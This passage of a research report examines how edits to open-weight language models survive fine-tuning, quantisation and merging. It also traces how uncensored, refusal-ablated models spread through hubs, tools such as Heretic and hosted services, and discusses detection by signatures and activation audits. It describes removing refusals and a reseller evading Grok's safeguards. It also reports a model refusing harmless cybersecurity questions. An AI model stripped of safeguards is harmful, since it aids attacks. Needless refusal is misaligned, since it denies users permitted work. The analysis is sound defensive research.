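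Fine-tuning is an unreliable way to remove a suspected planted falsehood, because some edits survived in every configuration in the table, and on GPT-J nearly all survived full fine-tuning. Findings also differ on which layers to train. Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted much better when fine-tuning left the edited layer alone. When they trained only the last few of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. Cheng and colleagues found little such protection in Llama 2. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, training only the unedited layers lowered the edits' success rate from 96% to 72%, compared with 66% after training only the edited layers.

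Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the edits. Wen and Zhang changed one layer and then trained layers far from it, while AlphaEdit spreads its changes over several layers. Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training some of the layers erases more than training all of them. This is harder to accept, because their figure for training all layers is 98% in this comparison but between 48% and 66% elsewhere, for the same model, editor and number of edits.

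### Removed knowledge can come back

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular content, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. A developer might use it when it is too late to filter the pretraining data. Filtering and unlearning produce models that behave similarly, but unlearning leaves much more of the unwanted content in the model.

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) made a Llama 3 model forget 400 questions and answers about invented writers. Gradient ascent, a simple method that runs training in reverse to make the model worse at chosen content, reduced accuracy on those questions to 2.8%. Khan and Sohel then fine-tuned the model for 50 steps on 200 unrelated general instructions, and accuracy rose to 43.6%. Models on which other unlearning methods had failed scored around 60%, so this brief training restored much of the accuracy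 that unlearning had removed. With SalUn, a more selective method, accuracy rose less, from 1.1% to 22.2%.

A model can't learn facts about invented people from unrelated instructions, so the knowledge must have stayed in the weights. Filtering the pretraining data would have prevented this.

### How rounding can erase a small change

Quantisation can have a similar effect without any training. In its simplest form, it divides the range of a model's weights into equal bins and replaces every weight with the middle of its bin. With $N$ bits there are $2^N$ bins, each of width

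$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

Suppose four-bit rounding divides the range from −0.8 to 0.8 into 16 bins of width 0.1 and replaces each weight with the midpoint of its bin. If an edit changes a weight from 0.234 to 0.236, both values round to 0.25 and the change disappears. If an edit changes a weight from 0.299 to 0.301, the weight crosses a bin boundary, so the values round to 0.25 and 0.35 and the change grows from 0.002 to 0.1.

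Let $\delta$ be the size of the change. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin and $\delta$ is smaller than the bin, the chance of crossing a boundary is $\delta/\Delta$. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, supply figures for a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights that had unlearned a set of BBC news articles. Unlearning changed the weights by an average of $2.97 \times 10^{-5}$ and left 83% of them exactly as they were. The 4-bit bins were 0.268 wide, so the chance of crossing is

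$$\frac{2.97 \times 10^{-5}}{0.268} \approx 0.00011$$

or 0.011%, about one weight in 9,000.

A direct count matches this quite well. Mishra and Mehreen rounded the weights of the original and unlearned models and counted how many ended up in the same bin in both. With one set of bins for the whole model, the share was 100.00% at 4 bits and 99.19% at 8 bits. With separate, narrower bins for each matrix, it was 99.94% and 99.00%.

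A bin width of 0.268 is unusually large because it comes from a single scale spanning the model's most extreme weights, whereas practical software gives each row or small block of weights its own scale. Mishra and Mehreen mention widths of 0.05 to 0.1 as typical. At those widths, the chance of crossing would be between 0.03% and 0.06%, which is still tiny.

The forgotten text partly came back after 4-bit quantisation. Mishra and Mehreen gave the models the openings of the articles and scored how closely the continuations matched the real text, from 0 to 100. Before quantisation, the original model scored 42.2 and the unlearned model scored 0. After quantisation, the original scored 36.2 and the unlearned model scored 24.4, about two thirds as high.

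This unlearning had also badly damaged the model. Its score on questions about articles it was supposed to remember had dropped from 53.9 to 0.7, and quantisation raised it to 49.0. Quantisation seems to have restored much of the original model, including the useful parts. The remedy proposed in *QUAIL*, which pushes the model's outputs further from the original during unlearning, made almost no difference to the copied text. The best version still scored 24.2 at 4 bits.

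### Why compression doesn't always undo an edit

The number of weights that cross a rounding boundary can understate how much of an edit survives. Suppose an edit should raise each of 10,000 weights by a hundredth of a bin. If the weights are evenly spread within their bins, rounding leaves about 9,900 unchanged and moves about 100 up by a whole bin. The total change is about 100 bins with or without rounding. An edit that works by pushing many weights in a coordinated pattern could therefore survive, with some added noise, even though 99% of the weights don't change.

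Other experiments found much less recovery than *QUAIL*. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on the same Llama 2 model, with news articles and with the Harry Potter novels. For ordinary unlearning, without LoRA, no score for remembered wording or remembered facts rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits in any of the 12 combinations of method and text. One method cut verbatim recall of the novels from 99.7 to 0, and it stayed at 0 after quantisation. Some of the news models had forgotten very little before quantisation, so they had little to recover, but this doesn't explain the result for the novels. The researchers nevertheless argue that 4-bit quantisation masks unlearning, and they recommend LoRA, which makes fewer but larger changes.

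Khan and Sohel got opposite results depending on how they stored the unlearning. They first kept it in a separate adapter and simulated rounding the adapter's weights to 4 bits. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% for GradDiff, a method that balances forgetting against keeping other knowledge. They then merged the adapters into the base weights, saved ordinary checkpoints and quantised those with standard software, which is much closer to what someone does with a published model.

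| Unlearning method | Merged, 16 bits | Merged, 8 bits | Merged, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7.0% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| SalUn | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| GradDiff | 4.3% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

At 4 bits the merged models retained less of the forgotten content than before rounding, and at 8 bits two of the three retained slightly more. Khan and Sohel give no score for other knowledge in these copies, so the 4-bit models may have become worse in general. They also conclude from their simulation that 8-bit rounding is harmless. However, the simulation gave an accuracy of zero even for models that had not been edited to forget anything, which suggests a problem with it.

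These studies show that quantisation can bring back unlearned content but often doesn't. The size of the original change and the rounding method probably both matter. A developer who relies on unlearning as a safeguard would have to test the compressed copies that people are likely to run, because a test at full precision doesn't show whether compression will bring the content back.

### What compression does to refusal

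The hobbyist in the earlier example quantised the consultant's model without meaning to alter its refusal training. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quantisation affects two safety-trained models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct.

Of the four methods Chen and colleagues tested, only AWQ compresses a model without also training it. They measured its effect with the models set to choose words more randomly than usual, which is known to weaken refusal. The original Llama model complied with 29.8% of harmful requests, the 8-bit copy with 39.1% and the 4-bit copy with 42.4%. Gemma's rate rose from 9.4% to 17.9% at 4 bits. The original Llama model complied with only 0.3% under ordinary settings, but that figure isn't a fair baseline for the compressed copies because most of the difference comes from the random word choice.

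A rise of 8 to 13 points is still substantial, and the usual quality checks would probably miss it. The 4-bit Llama copy scored 6.51 on a common chat benchmark, compared with 6.65 for the original.

The other three methods fine-tune the model on a small set of examples as part of compression. With QLoRA and ten harmless conversations, Llama's harmful-compliance rate under the standard test rose from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits and 41.7% at 8 bits. Since the number of bits made so little difference, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the increase. With ten openly harmful examples, the 4-bit rate reached 85.3%. Someone who downloads a compressed model usually can't tell which examples its publisher used.

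None of these compression studies tested refusal ablation, and Glass and colleagues left quantisation out of their experiment. They point out that it might restore an edited behaviour, as it can restore unlearned knowledge. There are reasons to expect ablation to survive quantisation better than unlearning does. Ablation removes the same direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and a coordinated change of this sort can survive rounding. The change is also fairly large. In a random matrix with 4,096 rows, removing one direction changes a typical entry by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of its size. In *Q-resafe*, compression made models refuse less, so it would be surprising if it restored refusal in a model that had lost it. A direct test would only require giving an ablated model the same harmful requests before and after quantisation.

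### Averaging weights and adding task vectors

Merging is cheap enough to run on an ordinary computer. The simplest kind takes two models with the same architecture and averages each pair of corresponding weights, often giving one model more influence than the other. A more flexible kind uses task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a specialist model and the base model it came from:

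$$\tau = \theta_{\text{specialist}} - \theta_{\text{base}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau$$

$\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the specialist to add. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in a maths specialist, its entry in the task vector is 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the merged weight is 0.54. Adding several task vectors combines several specialists. Popular refinements such as TIES and DARE first drop some of each specialist's changes to stop them from interfering with those of the others.

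The formula gives a simple prediction for refusal ablation. An ablated matrix is $W + a\,dd^{\top}W$ with a negative $a$, so its task vector is $a\,dd^{\top}W$. Merging it back into the original gives

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \lambda a\,dd^{\top}W$$

This is the same edit with its strength multiplied by $\lambda$. Merging an ablated model into a safe one should therefore remove some of the safe model's refusal, and a larger $\lambda$ should remove more.

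*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by testing 120 merged models, built from three chat models with two donors for each, four merging methods and five values of $\lambda$. One donor was a maths specialist and the other was a version of the chat model with its refusal removed. Each merged model received 400 harmful requests, and an answer counted as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed. Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests. With the refusal-removed donor, the rate was about 26% at $\lambda = 0.2$, 46% at 0.6 and 61% at 1. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17% to as much as 54%.

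The maths donor did no such damage to these two models. Their rates fell below the starting point at every value of $\lambda$, to as low as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Ma and colleagues don't consider this a real improvement, because most of it came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which the judges had scored wrongly. The result is still good evidence that a model can gain a skill without losing its refusals.

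Mistral-7B behaved differently. It gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests before merging and between 51% and 65% afterwards. The maths donor and the refusal-removed donor had similar effects. Perhaps any change easily disturbs weak refusal training, but the full experiment included only one model with such training, so the result could also be peculiar to Mistral.

The merging method hardly mattered, since the four methods gave rates within 3.5 points of each other. The donor's training mattered much more, and even a donor trained for a harmless purpose could still raise the harmful rate. In a further test on Qwen, a donor fine-tuned on general instructions raised it from 20% to 28%, and a donor that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning instead of ablation raised it to 47%.

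Those rates come from fixed requests, each asked once. When Ma and colleagues used disguised requests and automated attacks, some merged models that had looked safe complied much more often. In many cases the unmerged base model had the same weakness, so the merged model had inherited it.

People might merge a chat model with its own pretrained version to reduce the overconfidence that chat training tends to cause. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that average confidence on one set of hard science questions rose from about 40% in the pretrained models to over 90% in the chat models, without a matching gain in accuracy. Merging the two versions corrected part of this. For the two largest Gemma models, the best merge was also more than 4 points more accurate than the chat model on a test of general knowledge.

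However, the pretrained version was never trained to avoid harmful answers, so toxic output increased as the blend moved closer to it. Scores on hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues also report that no blend was less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. As with edited chat models, this is only partly reassuring, because a blend can be more capable than the pretrained model.

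Studies that find a large safety loss therefore mostly tested different merges from those that find almost none. Ma and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper by Hasan Hammoud and others, subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", as showing that careless merging degrades safety, which fits Ma and colleagues' own results for donors without refusals. A donor that kept its refusals and learned a narrow skill did little harm to a base model with strong refusal training. Someone choosing a merged model would want to know how each parent responds to harmful requests, which a description of the parents' skills doesn't show.

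None of these merging studies tested edited facts. By the same arithmetic, merging an edited model with its original would shrink the change to the matrix in proportion to $\lambda$. The model's answer would change abruptly, because a model outputs whichever answer is most probable, so a planted fact might survive at one value of $\lambda$ and disappear at a slightly lower one.

The table lists the results for each kind of edit, with the developer's own refusal training for comparison. Cells marked "Expected" are based on the reasoning above rather than a measurement.

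| Edit or safeguard | Further training | Quantisation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal ablation | The weight change survives. Its effect faded under supervised training and survived reinforcement learning | Expected to survive | Survives in part, and more strongly as the ablated model's share grows |
| Brevity edit | Survived reinforcement learning. Under supervised training it survived in three of five models and mostly or fully reversed in the other two | Expected to survive | Expected to fade as the edited model's share falls |
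| Edited facts | Usually fade, by anything from almost nothing to most of the edits, and sometimes give way to a third answer | Uncertain | Expected to survive or vanish depending on the edited model's share |
| Unlearned content | The unlearning partly reverses within 50 steps | The unlearning largely reversed in one study and mostly survived in another. In a third it partly reversed in a simulation with a separate adapter, but mostly survived in merged checkpoints | Expected to reverse in part if the other model still has the content |
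| Developer's refusal training | Often fades, by an unpredictable amount | Fades somewhat, and much more if compression includes fine-tuning | Survives with a safe donor and a strongly trained base, and fades with a donor that lacks refusal |

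## How edited models are copied and put to use

An edited checkpoint often reaches its users through several intermediaries. The maker alters the weights and uploads the result. A redistributor then quantises it into files that run on an ordinary computer and uploads them from a different account. A registry may list this copy so that people can download it by name from within the program that runs it, and a developer may build an application on it. Nearly all the evidence about this process concerns models edited to remove refusals, because their publishers advertise the change, unlike someone who plants a false fact in a model.

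### A census of uncensored models

The most detailed count of uncensored models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). A model is usually called uncensored if its maker deliberately removed its refusals, whether by refusal ablation, fine-tuning or merging. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched the Hub for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and included everything uploaded by 15 prolific publishers. The company then used GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 repositories, each holding one upload, into five groups.

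| GPT-5's label | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of an uncensored model | 8,164 |
| Merge | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

These are counts of repositories, so the same weights in three file formats may be counted three times. GPT-5 sorted each repository only once, and nobody checked its labels by hand. 10a Labs therefore can't give the count's precision (how many of the labelled models really lack refusals) or its recall (how many of the Hub's uncensored models it found). The census covers only the Hub and public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It leaves out private repositories, direct downloads and ModelScope, a large Chinese site for models. The figures are probably more reliable for comparing makers with redistributors than as exact totals.

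In an earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 models from the Hub and linked them by their declared parents and training data. They trained a neural network on 1,218 models known to be uncensored and an equal number with safeguards, then used it to label the rest. By July 2025 it had labelled 11,598 as uncensored. Lin and colleagues ran 84 of these and judged all of them uncensored, although the models still declined about three in ten harmful requests on average. Compressed copies made up 75% of the 11,598 models and 66% of the repositories that the later census kept, so both studies found that most uncensored uploads are copies of other people's work.

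Lin and colleagues also provide a small test of whether compression brings refusals back. Twelve compressed copies answered 68.1% of harmful requests, and the uncensored models they came from answered 71.9%. This fits the expectation that refusal ablation survives quantisation, but the test didn't separate ablated models from fine-tuned ones.

### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that made original edited models, and 61% of them had published only one. Compression is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 2,905, 936 and 364 of the 8,164 compressed copies, or 52% in total. The largest takes public requests through a partly automated system with about 3,000 discussions. The third-largest belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so uncensored models are a small part of the account's output.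 Only 24% of makers also redistribute models, and the census showed no sign that makers and redistributors coordinate.

Repackaging is a normal part of how open models reach their users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from the Hub in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. One of them, a community that converts models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor in the census, with 218 uncensored copies. Someone who removes a model's refusals can therefore rely on other people to compress it, as they do for most popular models.

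The average number of copies per original is

$$\frac{8{,}164}{3{,}471} \approx 2.4$$

Deleting an original with 2.4 compressed copies leaves 2.4 of the 3.4 repositories, or about 70%. Deleting every original in the census would leave all 8,164 compressed copies, each of which runs without the original.

The number of copies per original varies widely. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or roughly nine each, and without that maker the average falls to 1.9. Some originals presumably have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove the model from the Hub. Deleting an original also removes its full-precision weights, which are a better starting point for more fine-tuning or compression. This makes new copies harder to produce, but people can still use the existing ones.

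Removing a large redistributor would affect many more models at once. The account with 936 copies disappeared from the Hub after 10a Labs had collected its data. The company writes that copies of those models persist elsewhere but gives no count, so it is unclear how many of the 936 are still easy to find. Compression software is free and the Hub has its own quantisation service, so another account could replace many of the lost files if the originals were still online.

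### Copies on other platforms

Other websites copy models from the Hub to enlarge their own collections. Lin and colleagues searched five of these sites for 11,598 uncensored models, by author and model name, and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one site. Most were on OpenCSG and ModelScope. A person who wanted to remove a model everywhere would have to find it on each site and persuade each operator to delete it.

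When a platform changed its rules in 2025, users of image models quickly organised to copy the models elsewhere. In May, under pressure from payment companies, the image-generator sharing site Civitai banned models that recreate the appearance of real people. Many people had used these models to make sexual images of women without their consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models. Its users had already begun saving them, and they put more than 5,000 on the Hub, partly with software for uploading in batches.

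The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching the Hub for a celebrity's name didn't find them. People found them through an outside website that matched each copy to its old name, old address or hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. The reporter traced the copies using the website and a list of deleted models from two University of Zurich researchers.

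The same hashes would let a platform automatically recognise exact copies of a banned file. This wouldn't work for most of the language models in the census, because quantisation changes the file and therefore its hash.

### Ease of use and the number of uploads

10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications. It found 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025.

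For 22 months, makers published about 89 original edited models a month. In November 2025, many of them began to use Heretic, a free tool that automates refusal ablation, and over the next four and a half months the average rose to about 338 a month. The number of new applications had already begun to climb faster in mid-2025, so the increase in new models can't have started that rise.

10a Labs instead points to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, which has a registry of compressed, ready-to-use models. The descriptions of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from the Hub. Dolphin, a family of models fine-tuned to refuse less, is in Ollama's registry by default and powers 499 applications, or 30%. Models from the maker whose work led to about 1,800 compressed copies power only 109 applications, but these include some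 of the best-known projects and have more stars (GitHub's bookmarks) than the applications built on any other maker's models.

The evidence for Ollama's role is mostly timing, although developers would plausibly choose a model that works at once over one that needs preparation. AI coding assistants also made small applications much easier to write in 2025, and the census does not compare applications built on edited models with those built on ordinary models, which may have multiplied just as fast. Its data end only four months after the automated tool became popular, too soon to show whether the extra models eventually led to more applications.

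Automation changed who could make these models, because refusal ablation used to require some knowledge of a model's internal workings. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 before the automated tool Heretic to more than 1,055 by March 2026. Slightly more than half of Heretic's users published more than one model, compared with 25% to 31% of people who relied on fine-tuning.

Heretic accounts for only part of the increase. It was used to make 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, other methods produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier total of 89. Some of these may have been made with Heretic too, because 38% of the originals in the census have no tool listed.

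### What the applications do

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on missing safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. Neither category is for plainly harmless software, although 16% of the applications process documents. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%. Another 257 applications are cybersecurity tools, which a defender might use as readily as an attacker, and nine generate malware.

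Lin and colleagues got a very different result. Two security professionals read the code and descriptions of GitHub projects and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. Of those 14, 11 were for role-play, including one that imitates Hitler and produces racist hate speech, three were for storytelling, and none were for hacking.

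The gap has several possible causes. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, whereas the later census also searched for kinds of application, which could have turned up more hostile tools. Applications may also have changed between the two studies. No human checked the 25% figure, and it covers only the projects that one search found, so it doesn't show that a quarter of the people who use uncensored models do so maliciously. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so many probably have few users apart from their creators.

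Commercial websites show more about actual demand. Lin and colleagues examined sites that advertised uncensored chat and confirmed that 52 ran on uncensored open models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general chat, 10 hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual storytelling; some offered more than one. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and charged some of them $19.99 a month or more. It had renamed two Dolphin models, apparently to hide their origin, so customers couldn't tell whose edited weights they were using.

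The same study collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums known for selling malicious AI services. Only 32 of them involved uncensored models. Twenty of these advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the paid ones.

### Hosted services

The strongest open models are too large for a home computer. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* describes tests of Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The model wrote complete, working attacks on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos model succeeded in 56. After Anthropic ablated GLM-5.3, its refusal rate fell to 6%. But running the model at a useful speed takes enormous computing power, so the free weights are of little use to most people unless a company runs them.

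By autumn 2026, companies were selling that access. Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched an ablated version of GLM-5.3 around the start of September. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company promotes it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The company claims that the edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. That may be roughly true of its coding, but in Fafuła's investment experiment, two other ablated models made different decisions from their originals even when neither version refused.

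A hosted service's protections depend on its provider, which can screen requests and close accounts. Abliteration.ai told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company also offers a moderation layer with rules that customers set, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

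Closing one such service might not cut off its customers for long. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* advertises a single access point to ablated DeepSeek and GLM models from several providers, with automatic switching when one is unavailable. This makes hosted access harder to interrupt, much as having copies on several accounts makes downloads harder to interrupt.

Companies and hobbyists also build on each other's work. The company Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator and sells access to it. 10a Labs found 73 compressed copies of that model on the Hub, made by the same volunteers who compress other models. It also found 77 GitHub projects that use either the model or Venice.ai's service.

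Some services advertised as uncensored don't use edited weights. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reported that Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to criminals, was reselling access to xAI's closed model Grok, with tricks to get around its refusals. Similar tricks also work on unedited open models. In Anthropic's tests, a deceptive prompt got past the original GLM-5.3's refusals in 64% of attempts. Removing edited open-weight models from the market would therefore still leave criminals with other, less convenient options.

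### Legitimate uses

People have many lawful reasons to want a model that refuses less. Security testers need to imitate attackers, and a model that won't write attack code is little help. Some security firms told reporters that ablated models are valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary models themselves. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack to prepare for one. Safety researchers also need a copy of a model with its refusals removed to measure how much danger those refusals prevent, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

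Fiction is probably one of the most common uses. Of the models that Lin and colleagues labelled uncensored, 3,446 had descriptions or tags mentioning explicit role-play, and 2,369 had ones mentioning explicit storytelling. The researchers count both uses as malicious. Much of this is presumably fiction by and for adults, which is legal in many countries. However, some users of the role-play service described above had written scenarios involving child sexual abuse.

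Removing political censorship is easier to defend. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. It had the second-most likes of the 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' count. Researchers who treat every uncensored model as a threat will include models like this one. Similarly, some answers in Sokhansanj's tests counted as compliance only because they broke Chinese rules.

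Needless refusals also create demand for edited models. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused to answer harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Gizmodo suggests that Abliteration.ai is aimed at developers with this complaint.

Refusal ablation weakens refusal in general, so a copy made for one of these purposes, such as writing a novel, will also help with harmful ones, such as fraud. Perplexity aimed its retraining at particular subjects, which suggests that a user who objects only to certain refusals doesn't have to remove them all, though targeted training takes more work.

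Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, makes a broader case for unrestricted models. In WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, he compares AI to a search engine and objects that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. The concern about power is serious and doesn't depend on how dangerous any single answer is. The search engine comparison is weaker, since many models in the counter-terrorism pilot gave answers about weapons that went beyond what web searches had found.

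A chatbot can also encourage its user, which a list of search results normally doesn't. The National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, demonstrated ablated models to members of the US Congress and their staff in September 2026. According to NCITE (2026), a staff member got a step-by-step plan for a terrorist attack and then asked whether to carry it out, and the model answered yes. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the centre, told NPR that he worries most about the effect of such encouragement on someone with no other social contact.

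### Evidence on downloads, use and harm

Uncensored models are easy to find, and there are far more of them than two years ago. WXXI News reports over 6,000 ablated models on the Hub in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and cites NCITE's research that they now outnumber models uncensored by other methods. In September, NCITE put the number at more than 5,000 and said it was rising steadily. Neither explains how it counted, so the lower figure doesn't show a decline. Both totals probably include many compressed copies, since the 10a Labs census found only 3,471 originals made by any method.

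Download figures are harder to interpret. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, reports more than 3.5 million downloads for the roughly 4,800 models tagged as ablated in March 2026. The average is about 730 per model, but one model had 398,000. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for their wider group, or about 179 million in total, but roughly 50 million of those were for five unedited pretrained models, including the first Mistral 7B. The study's figure of more than 19 million installs for a single model is for that Mistral model, so it doesn't measure demand for edited ones.

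Download counts also don't show how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that the Hub counts requests for a model's files, including those from automated tests and bots, which inflate the totals for small models in particular. The counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy. Longpre and colleagues reduced the inflation by counting each user at most once a day for each model, but their figures still can't show what anyone did with the files.

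Most use is hidden because the models run on private computers. No provider has a log that would lead police to a user, but police who seize a computer may find the model and saved conversations on it. NCITE therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it writes that nobody, including law enforcement, can trace a user's prompts. Services that other people can observe provide better evidence of use. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the requests it monitored on demonstration applications hosted by Hugging Face were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or sexualise a person.

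The public evidence of harm from edited language models is mainly anecdotal. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a crime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody has established that an edited model made either person more dangerous, and WXXI also reports that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. Harm from image models is much better documented because the pictures circulate and the women in them can be identified. A fraudster's emails or an attacker's code usually don't show which model wrote them, so cases involving edited language models could be considerably more common than the public record suggests.

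## How to find out what was done to a checkpoint

Someone who downloads a checkpoint may not know how many people have altered it, or why. Exact methods can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but they don't show how a file that differs was changed. Statistical methods can analyze altered files, but they are sometimes wrong, and many need a trustworthy copy of the original for comparison.

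### Hashes and signatures

Changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one the publisher lists for the original, the two files are almost certainly identical. The hash doesn't show who made the list, which is what a digital signature is for.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The signing software lists every file in a checkpoint with its hash and signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recalculate the hashes. The list can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so the check also detects tampering with those files that malware scans would probably miss.

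A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, not that the model is safe or that its description is true. If the consultant in the earlier example had planted a false dose on purpose, the signature on the edited model would still be valid. The format also accepts self-issued certificates, so users need another way to find out whose key it is. A signature would have exposed PoisonGPT only to users who required a signature made with EleutherAI's own key.

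Some platforms have begun to use the format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

A checkpoint's hash also stops matching the original's after legitimate changes such as quantisation or conversion to another file format, as Messenger (2026) points out in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*. Model hubs host many compressed copies, so a mismatch is normal and shows only that something changed.

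Hashing each matrix separately would be more informative for a copy at the original precision, because a ROME edit would leave every matrix except one unchanged. Quantisation would change nearly all of them.

### Declared and inferred parentage

When no hash matches, the easiest evidence of a model's origin is the parent model that its publisher names on the model card, although the Hub doesn't check this. Laufer and colleagues built family trees of models from these declarations, including one with 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Such trees omit models whose publishers leave the field blank and misplace models with false entries. The rest of a model's public description is a poor substitute because, on average, two fine-tunes of the same parent have more similar descriptions than a parent and its fine-tune.

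The weights are better evidence. Models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, whereas fine-tuning and editing usually change the weights only slightly. The unlearning experiment on Llama 2 described earlier left 83% of the weights unchanged. A platform with a library of original models could therefore identify a model's family by finding the closest match. It is harder to tell which of two similar models came first, because the distance between them is the same in both directions.

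Laufer and colleagues report that Horwitz and others mapped the relationships within some model families and called for a map of the whole Hub. They also cite Sclocchi and others, who found that models with larger weights tend to be nearer the root of a family tree, which gives a clue to which model came first. Xu and Sheng use a model's refusal behaviour as a fingerprint of its origin, according to Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*. Knowing the parent lets a recipient compare the checkpoint with it, but doesn't show whether the differences matter.

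### Two signs of removed refusal

Hurtado designed an audit for platforms to check whether a checkpoint has lost its refusals. The audit calculates two numbers from that checkpoint and an attested reference, which is an original checkpoint whose identity the publisher has confirmed.

The activation gap measures how differently a model reacts to harmful and harmless requests. Hurtado used 500 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair start with the same verb and cover a similar topic, so that the main difference is whether a model should refuse. The audit finds the refusal direction in the reference, measures how far each model's activations point along it, and subtracts the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. It then takes the ratio

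$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the candidate}}{\text{gap in the reference}}$$

For example, if harmful requests average 10 in the reference and harmless ones average 2, the gap is 8. If the candidate's averages are 3 and 2, its gap is 1 and $\rho$ is 1/8, or 0.125. An intact model has a ratio near 1, and a model without refusals tends to have a ratio near 0.

The other number comes from the weights. The audit subtracts each of the candidate's matrices from the reference's and splits the difference into rank-one pieces of sizes $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, largest first. It then calculates the largest piece's share of the total:

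$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \ldots}$$

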